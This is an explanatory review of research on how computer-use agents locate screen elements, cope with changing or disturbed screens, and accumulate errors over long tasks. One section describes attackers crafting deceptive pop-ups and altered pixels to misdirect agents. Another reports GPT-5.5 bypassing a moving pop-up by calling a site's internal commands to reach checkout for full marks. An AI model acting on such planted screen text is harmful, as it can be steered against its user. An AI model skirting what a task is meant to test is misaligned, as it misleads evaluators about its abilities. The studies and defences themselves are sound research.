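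Zooming in can also crop out information the model needs. Empty spreadsheet cells look alike, so only the column letter and row number identify one as H11, and a tight crop usually excludes both. AdaGround therefore finds the two headers separately and clicks where the column and row cross. This recovered a few cells that zooming had lost, but a single pass over the whole screen did just as well on them. The method doesn't handle sliders or text cursors.

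AdaGround made some progress on instructions whose target isn't on the screen. It asks the model whether anything on the screen could carry out the instruction, and declines if both this answer and the check on the click are very negative. Of OSWorld-G's 54 impossible instructions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL declined 15 with AdaGround and the 32-billion-parameter version declined 8, while neither declined any without it.

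*What Happens Before Decoding?* (2026) points out that zooming and voting methods leave the model's internal process unchanged, so the model still has to select a target in one attempt each time it processes an image. Enlarging the image helps if the model couldn't make out the icon, but it won't help much if the model can clearly make out a sheet of paper with an arrow and doesn't associate it with "export".

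### Fine-tuning on labelled screens

Knowledge of that kind has to come from training. The most direct approach is fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the task. Each example here is a screenshot with an instruction and the correct position.

In *GUI-360°*, Mu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produced such examples automatically. They collected requests about Word, Excel and PowerPoint from help pages, forums and search logs, and had an agent carry them out in Windows. Windows' accessibility interface supplied the exact box around each control. The agent completed only 26% of the tasks, but this still left 79,487 steps for grounding practice.

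Fine-tuning on the new examples raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 35.8% to 82.3% on the project's own test, and UI-TARS 1.5 from 62.3% to 82.5%. The gap between the two models shrank from 26.5 points to 0.2, so the new examples seem to have mattered more than earlier training on interfaces. Excel remained the hardest program, at about 80%. An average Excel screenshot contained over 400 labelled elements, compared with about 64 in PowerPoint.

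These are large gains, but the training and test screens come from the same three programs and the same 66 document templates. The results show that a model can learn particular software very well, but not how it would do in a program it wasn't trained on. The examples also cover only controls that Windows can list, which leaves out some of the elements for which an agent most needs vision.

### Rewarding any click inside the box

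Fine-tuning usually trains a model to predict the centre of the target. Yang and colleagues argue against this because it penalises clicks that land inside the target but near its edge. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries an answer and receives a reward. Like the point-in-box measure, the reward is 1 if the click lands inside the target and 0 if it doesn't.

The model makes several attempts at each instruction, and training compares them with one another:

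advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an instruction and two of them hit, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each hit has an advantage of about +1.73 and each miss about −0.58, so training makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely. If all eight hit or all eight miss, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that instruction. The examples therefore have to be hard enough for the model to fail sometimes, but not always.

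GTA1's seven-billion-parameter model scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, the hardest test, with the simplest reward, which was for clicks alone. Adding a reward for writing out its reasoning first lowered the score to 46.9%, and adding one for drawing the target's box accurately instead lowered it to 42.2%. Reasoning did help in a live phone environment, where the model also had to consider the task and its previous steps.

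The 32-billion-parameter version reached 63.6%, but it declined none of OSWorld-G's impossible instructions because the reward provided no incentive to do so. The researchers also report trouble choosing custom foreground and background colours in the image editor GIMP.

### Training in both directions

BiGrounder trains the model to write an instruction for a given point on the screen, as well as to find the point for a given instruction. Shi and colleagues reversed 2.24 million ordinary examples, so that each task made up half of the fine-tuning data.

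They then used both skills in reinforcement learning. The model sees a control in the portal, say the calendar icon, and writes four instructions for it, such as "open the date picker for the hotel stay". It then tries to follow each one four times. The model is rewarded for an instruction only if it is close in meaning to the original instruction and at least one attempt lands on the icon. The second condition matters because a sentence can resemble the original and still point to the wrong control. Without it, the average score over five benchmarks was 70.1%, compared with 72.8% for the full method.

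The base model, Qwen3-VL-4B, averaged 65.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised this to 66.9%, and fine-tuning in both directions to 67.6%. Reinforcement learning in the usual direction then gave 70.9%. The reverse task therefore adds about two to three points, and the rest of the gain comes from data and rewards that other methods also use. In live OSWorld tasks with the same planner, the improvement over the base model was 2.6 points.

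### Drags, sliders and drawing

Nearly all of the tests and training described so far involve single clicks. In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, a study by Microsoft and several universities, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also examined more complex interactions, such as drags and drawing. They ran GPT-5.4 on nearly 200 office, web and game tasks and analysed the failures that weren't due to the test machine. In office work, grounding was the main source of error, and the failure rate was far higher for complex interactions than for simple clicks. The researchers conclude that rare, complex interactions account for a disproportionate share of failed tasks.

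In tests in the spring, GPT-5.4 scored 44.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's score, so grounding errors probably cause a smaller share of failures in the newest models. It is less clear whether dragging has improved as much as clicking, because the benchmarks that laboratories usually report don't measure the two separately.

A slider shows why these actions are harder. One of the study's test instructions is to drag a video's progress bar to about 10 minutes and 15 seconds. No label marks that spot, so the model has to work out where it is. If the video lasts 41 minutes and the bar is 1,200 pixels long, the spot is a quarter of the way along, 300 pixels from the left. A click that is 15 pixels off would still hit a large button, but the same error here moves the video by about half a minute. The drag also fails if the model misses the slider's handle at the start.

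Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark for such actions, CUActSpot, with 206 handmade samples. A drag passes only if its points fall in all the required regions, and some samples also have forbidden regions, where any point means failure. They also generated about 50 million artificial examples and trained their own model, Phi-Ground-Any-4B, on about 19 million of them and some human demonstrations. Because a program draws each table, page of text or slide with shapes, the exact position of every cell, letter and corner is known. OpenAI's o3 then writes instructions and calculates the coordinates for them. For examples of tracing a boundary, the researchers used an existing collection of photographs with outlined objects.

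| Test | GPT-5.4 | Phi-Ground-Any-4B | The same model after extra click training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controls | 73.7% | 44.7% | 52.6% |
| Text | 43.8% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| Tables | 87.5% | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| Shapes and drawings | 65.6% | 40.6% | 32.8% |
| Photographs | 47.6% | 33.3% | 19.0% |
| CUActSpot overall | 63.6% | 44.4% | 36.5% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 44.5% | 26.3% | 41.5% |

Extra training on clicks in common software raised the model's ScreenSpot-Pro score by 15 points but made it worse at everything in CUActSpot except ordinary controls. A developer who checked only ScreenSpot-Pro would have seen the improvement and missed the decline. Some models do well on ScreenSpot-Pro and very badly on CUActSpot. MAI-UI-8B, for example, scores 65.8% on the first and 15.3% on the second.

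The variety of training data seems to matter more than the amount. A model trained on two million examples of ordinary controls scored 14.8%. Adding text, tables, shapes, photographs and human demonstrations raised the score to 37.1%, whereas more training on any one kind of data soon stopped helping. The trained model got at least one sample right in 27 of the 33 types of action, although its artificial data covered only 20. But some closely related skills don't transfer. According to the researchers, learning to click a filled table cell doesn't teach a model to click a blank one.

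The exact scores warrant some caution because each category has only a few dozen samples, and the researchers reported the best of many versions of their model saved during training, which slightly inflates its scores. The drop after click training is too large and too consistent for these problems to explain.

### Unfamiliar software

Qwen3-VL-32B with AdaGround's zooming scored 75.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro but 52.5% on the basic instructions in UI-Vision, a less well-known benchmark with 83 desktop applications. Target size can't account for the difference, because UI-Vision's median target is 26 pixels on the shorter side, about the same as ScreenSpot-Pro's.

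Part of the difference may be that developers have had longer to prepare for ScreenSpot-Pro. Zhang and colleagues found gaps of more than 20 points between the two benchmarks for many recent models, and smaller gaps for several older ones. They warn that the gaps aren't direct evidence of overfitting, since the benchmarks differ in other ways. Their own click training, which may have included some of the same software, raised both scores considerably.

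The old expense portal is less like the training data than anything in either benchmark. Its owner could in principle fine-tune a small model on it, and the results from Word and Excel suggest that this would work well. But Mu and colleagues got their labels from the accessibility interface. If a portal's icons have no names in that interface, someone would have to label them by hand.

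## Screens that change, mislead or hide their state

Fine-tuning on the expense portal would teach a model to find the controls in still screenshots, but the portal changes during use. A field fills in, a message appears for two seconds, or the session expires. The agent has to work out what has changed since its last screenshot and whether it caused the change. Neither ScreenSpot-Pro nor OSWorld-G measures this.

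### Reading the effect of an action

Two different states can look almost the same on screen. A saved document may differ from an unsaved one by a single character in the title bar, and a screenshot doesn't normally show what is on the clipboard. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tested how well models cope with this. Its 2,013 test items were made from recordings of people doing 50 office tasks on a Linux desktop, such as saving a spreadsheet and reopening it to check the formulas.

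In 1,550 of the items, the model sees the screen shortly before and after one action. It must identify the action as a click, drag, scroll, typing or keyboard command, and give details such as where the click landed. Each of the other 463 items has three screenshots, taken seconds or minutes apart, which the model must put in chronological order. In 105 of these sets, one screenshot is a decoy from a different recording. The model isn't told which sets contain a decoy, so there are 12 possible answers and a random guess is right 8.3% of the time.

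The decoy represents an error that is easy to make in everyday work. If last month's expense claim is open in another window, an agent may mistake it for the current claim and conclude that the hotel receipt is already attached.

Gemini 3.6 Flash did best of the eight models. It got 65.1% of the sets without a decoy exactly right and, when it also had a description of the task, 65.7% of the sets with one. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 57.3% and 52.4%. These scores may overstate the models' accuracy, because models could retry an item up to three times and the best attempt counted.

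Putting screenshots in order was harder than spotting the decoys, which were screenshots from other work. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.8 identified 102 of the 105 decoys but got only 54 of those 102 sets completely right. That means it put the two remaining screenshots in the right order about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini 3.6 Flash did so 69% of the time.

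Some weaker models hardly seem to have used the content of the screenshots to put them in order. In 38% to 46% of their wrong answers, GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3 repeated the order in which they had received the screenshots. This shortcut would do little harm in a working agent, where the harness supplies the screenshots in the right order, but it wouldn't help the agent notice that its last click had no effect.

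Models identified clicks more accurately than any other action. The best model scored 0.96 for clicks on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed actions and false reports. The best score for drags was 0.76, and no model recognised more than 63.4% of them. Keyboard commands were harder still, and no model named the exact keys in more than 46.4% of cases. That is less surprising, since a command such as Save may change almost nothing on the screen.

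A working agent knows which action it sent, but it has to judge from the screen whether the action took effect. A model that can't see that a drag has happened is unlikely to notice one that failed. In the portal, after clicking "Paid personally", the agent has to compare two nearly identical screenshots to find out whether it ticked the box or cleared it.

It is less clear how much this skill matters for finishing tasks. Holo 3.1, a small model from H Company, ordered only about a quarter of the sets correctly, although Pillai and colleagues chose it for its strong results on OSWorld-Verified. An agent can apparently complete many short tasks by relying on its own record of what it did. That record is less useful when something else changes the screen. Models did worst on recordings in which the task or situation changed partway through, for example when an email recipient was corrected,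 and the best average on those was 47.7%. The tests date from July 2026, before that autumn's models were released.

### A pop-up that moves before the click arrives

One task in *OSWORLD 2.0* is to select a suite at a Paris hotel on a booking site. A pop-up with a discount offer drifts around the results page, and the agent has to close it before choosing the hotel. In one run, the screenshot showed the pop-up in the upper right, but by the time the agent clicked on the close button, the pop-up had moved to the lower left. After another attempt, it was still open, in the middle right. The agent had located the button correctly each time, but on a screenshot that was already out of date.

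XLANG Lab and its collaborators argue that no amount of extra reasoning can make up for this delay. More reasoning could even make the problem worse, since the pop-up keeps moving while the agent thinks. However, Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout, so the delay doesn't always prevent success. GPT-5.5 also reached the checkout, but after repeated trouble with the page, it read the site's code and used the site's internal commands to open the checkout directly. It got full marks for the task without showing that it could close a moving window.

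Six tasks in the benchmark involve screens that move continuously. GPT-5.5 completed three of them and Claude Opus 4.7 two, while the other three models completed none. GPT-5.5 passed one of the six, a browser game, by writing a script that monitored the screen and pressed the keys. Using an ordinary program for the fast part is a sensible way to work around a slow reaction time, but it requires access to code and makes the scores a poor measure of how well the model itself keeps up.

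Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, call an action stale if it was valid for the screenshot but is no longer valid when it reaches the screen. They cite an earlier measurement of the average gap between screenshot and action on OSWorld, which was 6.5 seconds. In their test on 100 OSWorld-Verified tasks, an agent based on the large model MiMo-V2.6-Flash took a stale action in 17.4% of its steps. In 9.6% of steps, the harness took a screenshot before the interface had finished changing.

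Their remedy, NightWatch, is a second model with only 0.8 billion parameters that watches the screen while the main model works. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared and whether the target of the next click is still there. Depending on the answers, simple rules can do three things:

- interrupt the main model's reasoning and start again from the current screen
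- discard an action just before the harness sends it
- end the wait after an action as soon as the screen has settled

NightWatch cut stale actions to 8.3% of steps and early screenshots to 2.6%. Task completion rose from 66.3% to 68.0%, less than the variation between runs, so most of the stale actions must have been harmless, or at least easy to recover from. That makes sense on OSWorld, where the screen rarely changes unless the agent acts. NightWatch discarded only about three actions per hundred tasks there, so most of the improvement probably came from taking screenshots at better moments.

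The delay should matter more on web pages that move by themselves. On 49 such tasks, the success rate was 39.5% with the ordinary loop and 44.2% with NightWatch. But the ordinary loop scored 33.3% when the researchers rebuilt it in their own software and ran it again, so the 4.7-point gain could be chance. The evidence for the check before each click is better. With the check, the target had changed in 3.6% of aimed actions by the time they were sent, compared with 15.9% without it. In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent chose a cyan square, but the squares rotated during the 5.8 seconds it took to produce the click. NightWatch discarded the click, which would have landed on orange.

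The check has to distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong. A rival method that only compared the pixels around the target did worse than no check at all, mostly because it couldn't make this distinction. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that their method can't help when the screen changes faster than the main model can respond. On the booking site, NightWatch would probably discard one click after another and never close the pop-up.

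### Messages that vanish between screenshots

The expense portal might confirm a saved draft with a message that disappears after two seconds. An agent that takes a screenshot every three to five seconds may miss it, and may then save the draft again or report that saving failed. Better grounding would not help, because the message isn't in any screenshot.

Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, built 100 browser tasks that an agent can't solve from occasional screenshots. In one, a page rotates through five customer reviews and the agent has to count how many contain the word "excellent". Others involve brief notifications, screen recordings, live dashboards and spoken instructions.

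The researchers then gave existing models a way to observe continuously. Software samples the screen about three times a second and, for each step, keeps up to five frames that show a change. It also transcribes speech. At each step, the model writes a short note on what is new, which stays in its record after the images are removed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 38% of the tasks with the ordinary loop and 82% with the full system. GPT-5.4 went from 37% to 57%.

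It would be easy to conclude that the models had simply been missing frames. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at each stage suggest otherwise:

| What the model received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary screenshots | 38% |
| The same, in a more structured prompt with a list of the page's controls | 57% |
| Extra frames added | 58% |
| Speech transcripts added | 64% |
| The model's own written notes added | 82% |

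The better prompt raised the score by 19 points without any extra frames, and adding the frames alone raised it by one more point. The frames became useful only when the model had to describe them. The model still scored 74% when the software deleted its notes after it wrote them, so part of the benefit seems to come from describing the frames. Each configuration's score comes from a single run, and repeats of the full system scored 78% and 76%, so the smaller differences in the table are uncertain.

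More images can also hurt performance. The extra frames lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score by 12 points, regardless of what they showed. Several models did worse at browser games because the extra processing slowed the agent down.

*AOHP* (2026), an open-source harness built into the operating system, instead stores short-lived notifications in a buffer so that the agent can read them later. This would catch the portal's message only if that message went through the system's notifications, and many web pages display such messages themselves.

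### New zoom levels, themes and resolutions

A screen can also change from one day to the next. The company may give the portal a new theme, or the employee may plug in a different monitor. A person barely notices, but a model may have learned what the screen looked like before.

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) varied one thing at a time. They took 390 steps from archived copies of real websites and prepared four versions of each page: the original, one with a new visual style and shuffled buttons, one at 70% browser zoom, and one with smaller text. For each target, they wrote a direct instruction that names it ("click the Submit button") and a relational one that gives its position ("click the button above Email"). They tested three seven-billion-parameter models, including UI-TARS 1.5 and GTA1.

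The 70% zoom lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, depending on the model and the type of instruction. The new style and the smaller text had little effect on average accuracy. But restyling changed the outcome for 698 of 4,680 answers, or about 15%. Of these, 378 went from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. If the portal gets a new theme, the agent may start to miss the one icon that the claim depends on, even if its overall accuracy stays the same.

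Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions at a fixed scale, and they did see models click where the target would have been before the zoom. But a 70% zoom also halves the area of every target, which makes targets harder to hit, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

The study's largest drops, from 27 to 56 points, came from the relational instructions rather than changes to the screen. On unaltered pages, UI-TARS 1.5 fell from 91.0% to 35.0% and GTA1 from 92.8% to 65.8%. This weakness matters when a separate planner has to describe one of two identical icons by its position. Further training on altered pages made UI-TARS 1.5 slightly worse, but that training adjusted only a tiny fraction of the model's parameters, so a fuller run might do better.

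Unlike those tests of single clicks, *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined whole tasks. It added nine kinds of everyday disturbance to the original OSWorld tasks, including pop-ups, a different screen resolution, subtitles across the screen, overlapping windows and a lost network connection. The paper also presents a modified agent with extra training and a second, monitoring model called an onlooker. The table compares this agent with the original, UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

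| Disturbance | Original agent | Modified agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 27.8% |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 21.5% |
| Login check | 10.5% | 20.2% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 21.2% |
| Minimised application | 20.8% | 24.5% |
| Lost network connection | 22.0% | 23.1% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| Subtitles | 22.8% | 26.5% |
| Marks on the screen | 23.3% | 27.3% |

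A changed resolution, pop-ups and a login check each more than halved the original agent's successes, for different reasons. Several other disturbances made hardly any difference. When the resolution changes, the agent's clicks can miss their targets, which is a localisation failure. When a pop-up appeared, the agent often clicked on it even though the button it needed was in full view. The login check required a password that the agent didn't have, and it kept trying when it should have stopped and asked for help.

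An agent can also see an unexpected change well enough but misunderstand what happened. When a stray click opened a menu, the agent focused on the menu and abandoned the file it had been creating. When a window closed by itself, the agent assumed that its own last action had closed it.

Neither *GUI-Perturbed* nor *AgentHijack* tested the strongest current agents, which may handle disturbances much better. UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks even without a disturbance, and the general models in the same study, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did far worse.

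### Screens designed to mislead

The pop-ups in *AgentHijack* were ordinary interruptions, but an attacker can choose a pop-up's text, position and timing to misdirect an agent. Su and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a pop-up appearing between the agent's screenshot and its click can lower task success by 47%.

An agent is vulnerable to this because it relies mainly on the screenshot to know what is happening, and other people control much of what a screenshot contains. The portal draws the form, but an advertiser may supply a banner and a stranger may have written the email in the next window. The model receives all of this as one image, along with the employee's request, and nothing in the pixels reliably shows who wrote which part. A line such as "Your session has expired, click here to continue" might be a true message from the portal or a lie from someone else, and the two can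 look identical. The model also has to treat the line as information about the screen, not as an instruction from the employee, although it receives both as input to interpret and act on.

Small changes to a screenshot's pixels can shift a model's answer even when a person would see nothing wrong. In *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025) tested models such as UGround on images with natural noise, alterations meant to cause any error, and alterations meant to cause a specific error. The models were highly sensitive to the deliberate alterations and to low resolution.

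An altered image can stop an agent from finding the Submit button, while a deceptive pop-up can persuade it to click something else even when the button is still visible. Better vision may help with the first problem but won't do much for the second, because a model that sees the screen accurately will still read the false message. A tester could distinguish the two by leaving the pop-up on the screen and asking the agent only to point at Submit. If it points correctly but clicks the pop-up during the full task, its grounding is fine and its judgement is at fault. *AgentHijack* doesn't include this comparison. Its examples show that the target was visible, which makes distraction the likelier explanation but doesn't prove it.

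The best measured defence against pop-ups in these studies is the modified agent in *AgentHijack*. Sun and colleagues trained it in disturbed environments and added an onlooker model that kept describing what had changed on the screen. With pop-ups present, the original agent kept about 42% of its normal success rate and the modified one about 77%. Both the training and the onlooker contributed, and larger onlooker models gave larger gains. But the training tasks came from the same benchmark as the test tasks, so the improvement may be smaller with unfamiliar pop-ups. The defence gave almost no benefit when the screen resolution changed, which is consistent with it mainly improving the agent's judgement of events rather than its clicking accuracy.

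NightWatch's check before each click may help with pop-ups that appear at the last moment, because it tests whether the target is still there and whether anything covers it. It doesn't protect the agent if a false message was already in the screenshot and the agent believed it. A human supervisor doesn't remove the risk either, because manipulative page design can mislead people too.

The evidence for both defences comes from accidental disturbances or pages that change by themselves. Neither study tested its defence against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts the screen to get past it.

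## How errors add up over a long task

Most expense claims involve no attacker and no drifting pop-up, and a current agent will get nearly every step of such a claim right. The simple claim takes about a dozen turns, but the workflows in OSWorld 2.0 took Claude Opus 4.7 an average of 318 tool calls. In a task that long, even a small error rate per step can make most attempts fail.

### Accuracy per step and success per task

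Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. If the steps are independent and any error is fatal, then

success = pⁿ

An agent that is right 98% of the time would finish 36% of 50-step tasks and 0.2% of 318-step tasks.

Many errors are repairable, however. If the agent picks 13 March and sees the wrong date in the next screenshot, it can reopen the calendar and pick the 14th. Let the recovery rate r be the probability that the agent notices an error and repairs it before it ruins the task. A step is then fatal only if the agent makes an error and fails to repair it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − r). So

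success = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

With p still at 0.98, the formula gives:

| Recovery rate | 12 steps | 50 steps | 318 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 36% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 61% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 98% | 90% | 53% |

Halving the number of errors helps exactly as much as halving the share that go unrepaired, because task success depends only on the product of the two. To finish 90% of 318-step tasks, an agent can leave only about one error unrepaired per 3,000 steps. At 98% accuracy per step, it would have to repair more than 98% of its errors.

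### What the formula leaves out

An agent with 98% accuracy makes about six errors in 318 steps, and if it needs five steps to notice and undo each one, the repairs add 30 steps to the task. That is manageable, but an agent that keeps repeating a failed repair can use up its whole step limit.

Errors also cluster in certain tasks. Suppose an agent never errs in half of its tasks and errs on 4% of steps in the other half, perhaps because those tasks use an unfamiliar program. Its average accuracy per step is still 98%, but if it never recovered from an error, it would finish 56% of 50-step tasks, not the 36% given by the formula. At 318 steps it would finish about 50%, not 0.2%. Average accuracy per step is therefore of little use for predicting success on long tasks unless one also knows how the errors are spread across tasks.

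The formula treats all steps as equally important, too, although some misclicks do far more harm than others.

Finally, the steps aren't independent, because the agent builds on what it has already read. Suppose the hotel receipt shows €184.50 and the agent reads €134.50. It may then type €134.50 into the right field, write an explanation that mentions €134.50, and check that the two figures agree. Every later step is correct given the misreading, but the claim is wrong. This is a silent error, one that the agent doesn't notice and keeps building on. Skill at repairing mistakes doesn't help, because the agent has no reason to start a repair.

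### Steps without progress in OSWorld-Pro

Checking the formula against real agents requires information about individual steps, which most benchmarks don't record. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in September, provides this information. It divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, which an agent mostly has to complete in order. People labelled every step of a set of recorded runs, noting which subgoal it aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress. The researchers then used these labels to choose an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, which assessed the runs of 14 models.

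Claude Opus 4.8 did best. It averaged 67 steps per task and made progress on 89.6% of the steps aimed at a feasible subgoal. It completed 77.7% of the tasks, but would have completed only about 0.06% if a single step without progress were enough to fail a task.

Many of the steps without progress probably weren't errors. An agent makes no progress when it waits for a page to load, opens a menu to see what is in it, or scrolls back to check a total, but none of these is a mistake. This is a more likely way to reconcile the figures with the recovery formula than assuming that every step without progress was an error and that the agent repaired 96% of them. The label is also partly a matter of judgement. Wang and colleagues give the example of a step that adds both a feature and a bug to a program, which a reasonable judge could count either way.

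The judge was also much less reliable at assessing progress than completion. Its verdicts on whether a subgoal was complete matched people's in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% for a second person. Its F1 score for identifying whether a step made progress was 74.7 out of 100, compared with 94.1 for a second person. The completion rates are therefore more trustworthy than the step-by-step figures.

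Even so, the gap in task success between Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open model, and GPT-5.6 Sol is hard to explain by a noisy judge. Qwen made progress on 80.0% of its steps and Sol on 78.9%, and they took a similar number of steps per task, 48.5 and 53.3. The simple formula predicts similar success rates, but Qwen completed 32.1% of the tasks and Sol 74.8%. The difference must come from which steps went wrong and what each agent did next, or from when it stopped.

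Claude Opus 4.8's missed subgoals were concentrated in a minority of tasks, as one would expect when each subgoal depends on the one before. Opus completed 86.7% of the feasible subgoals, and each task had about nine. With independent misses, it would have completed only about 27% of tasks, but it completed 77.7%. If the failed tasks had as many subgoals as the others, Opus missed about 60% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed. GPT-5.6 Sol missed about 27%, so it seems to have got much further before failing.

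### Clicks, drags and strong models

The same record separates the steps by type of action. The percentages for clicks, drags and keyboard actions are the shares of steps that made progress:

| Model | Clicks | Drags and pointer moves | Keyboard | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% | 92.6% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.3% | 41.0% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% | 73.7% | 74.8% |
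| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% | 54.8% | 39.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% | 79.3% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% | 78.2% | 28.9% |

Drags made progress less often than clicks for all 14 models, which fits the earlier finding that training on clicks doesn't carry over to other pointer actions. The gap between strong and weak models is widest for clicks. MiniMax M3 often missed its target, for example by clicking beside the X when trying to close a window. Wang and colleagues report that the Claude and GPT-5.6 models rarely did this.

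Better pointing had little effect on how many tasks the strong models completed. From Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, the share of drags that made progress rose by 33 percentage points, but the completion rate rose by only one. Perhaps few tasks depend on a drag, or Opus 4.7 usually found another way after a drag failed. Opus 4.8 also took fewer steps per task (67, down from 99), and better dragging may be part of the reason.

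### How repairs fail

When an agent can't complete a subgoal, it usually doesn't stop right away. Claude Opus 4.8 took an average of 6.7 steps on each subgoal it completed and 12.1 on each feasible one it never completed. MiniMax M3 averaged 21.2 and 64.3 steps, respectively. On impossible subgoals, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist, Claude Opus 5 gave up after about 10 steps and Claude Sonnet 5 after about 40. These steps use up the user's time and money, and the agent may change other things along the way.

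In *MatToolBench*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 204 tasks with materials-science software, much of which has crowded toolbars and gives little feedback. The best model fully completed only 25% of the tasks that required the graphical interface, within a limit of 50 steps. The researchers then inspected runs by one model, ByteDance's Doubao-seed-1-8, and found at least one grounding error in about 30% of those on the graphical interface. The agent corrected itself in half of the runs with errors and never recovered in the rest.

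In one of the failed runs, the agent had to arrange two spectra side by side in Avantage, a program for analysing X-ray measurements. Several of the program's toolbar icons look alike, and the agent kept clicking the wrong one. Each wrong click opened another data grid. By step 40 there were 19 grids and the spectra were still not side by side, and the agent eventually ran out of steps. It could have just tried again if the misclicks had done nothing, but each one made the screen more cluttered.

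In another run, the agent got stuck without making anything worse. While trying to open a file, it clicked back and forth between two neighbouring folder entries, and the screen at step 49 was identical to the one at step 45. An ordinary program that compared recent screenshots could probably detect a loop like this, but the growing number of data grids would be harder to detect because the screen kept changing.

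Some errors matter far more than others because of where they occur. JADE, a program for X-ray diffraction, opens with a dialog that accepts only reference patterns. If the agent tries to load its own data there, it gets permanently stuck. Doubao-seed-1-8 completed 5% of the JADE tasks without workflow instructions and 25% with them. The instructions included a warning to close the dialog first.

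The agent may also stop too early. In one run, it had to import a spectrum and switch on a stacked display. It saw that the "Display Modes" tab was highlighted, as it is by default, and declared the task complete after six steps with nothing imported. This misreading of the screen was a silent error. Across the models, 40% to 70% of the graphical runs that the agent ended itself were failures. Not all of these were silent errors, because an agent could also end a run by declaring the task impossible.

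Agents that write code instead of clicking can also make silent errors. Wu and colleagues found scripts that used nanometres where the task required ångströms and ran without an error message. The agent had a result in the expected place, but it was off by a factor of ten.

### Noticing an error and repairing it

The recovery rate combines two abilities, noticing an error and repairing it. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measure them separately with a test called GUI-RobustEval. They collected about 1,500 failed runs by 12 agents on OSWorld. Experts identified the step where each run first went wrong and fixed any unrelated earlier mistakes. In each of the 1,216 test cases, the software replays a run up to the wrong step, continues for zero, one, three or five further steps, and then hands control to the agent under test. The earlier actions appear in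 that agent's history as if they were its own.

| Agent | Noticed the error at once | Success, depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 65.4% | 55.1% | 46.1% | 36.9% | 33.5% |
| RoTS-32B | 58.8% | 49.7% | 41.8% | 36.5% | 33.2% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 38.0% | 39.6% | 34.2% | 27.8% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with Jedi-7B | 34.6% | 55.8% | 44.2% | 32.2% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.1 alone | 33.9% | 23.4% | 16.5% | 13.1% | 11.2% |

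Depth is the number of steps taken after the wrong step before the agent took over. The paper describes depth 0 both as the moment just after the error and as a run with only correct steps, so the fall in success rate from depth 1 onwards is safer evidence. By depth 5, every agent in the table had lost more than a fifth of its depth-1 success rate, and four of the five had lost more than a quarter. Bu and colleagues suggest this happens because the program moves further from the state it should be in and the agent's own history increasingly supports the mistaken course.

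After an agent detects an error, such as opening the wrong menu, it still has to click the right target to repair it. GPT-5.1 detected about a third of the errors with or without Jedi-7B to do the pointing, but it finished more than twice as many tasks with Jedi-7B.

Agents also struggle to repair errors they don't notice. If Qwen3-VL-Plus repaired all the errors it noticed immediately and no others, its recovery rate would be about 0.65. With that recovery rate and 98% accuracy per step, the formula gives 70% success over 50 steps and 11% over 318. In practice, an agent can also notice an error several steps later, when it is harder to repair.

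Agents recovered much less often from a bad plan or a wrong belief about their progress than from a slip such as a misplaced click. The effect of a slip is usually visible in the next screenshot, but an agent that wrongly believes it has attached the receipt may see nothing unusual until the accounts department replies.

Training can help agents recover from mistakes. Bu and colleagues trained RoTS-32B on 800,000 examples, a tenth of which showed an agent recognising and correcting a mistake. In a smaller experiment, corrections of agents' own mistakes helped considerably more than corrections of people's mistakes. But when corrections made up 30% of the examples, the agent did worse on OSWorld than with none, apparently because it reflected needlessly.

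Another approach is to catch errors before they happen, which is the only approach that works for actions that can't be undone. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, trained a second model, the critic, to check each proposed action. The software marks the exact spot of the proposed click on the screenshot. The critic identifies what is under the mark, predicts what the click will do, and either approves it or explains the problem so the agent can try again. It also keeps a short record of what the agent has achieved so far.

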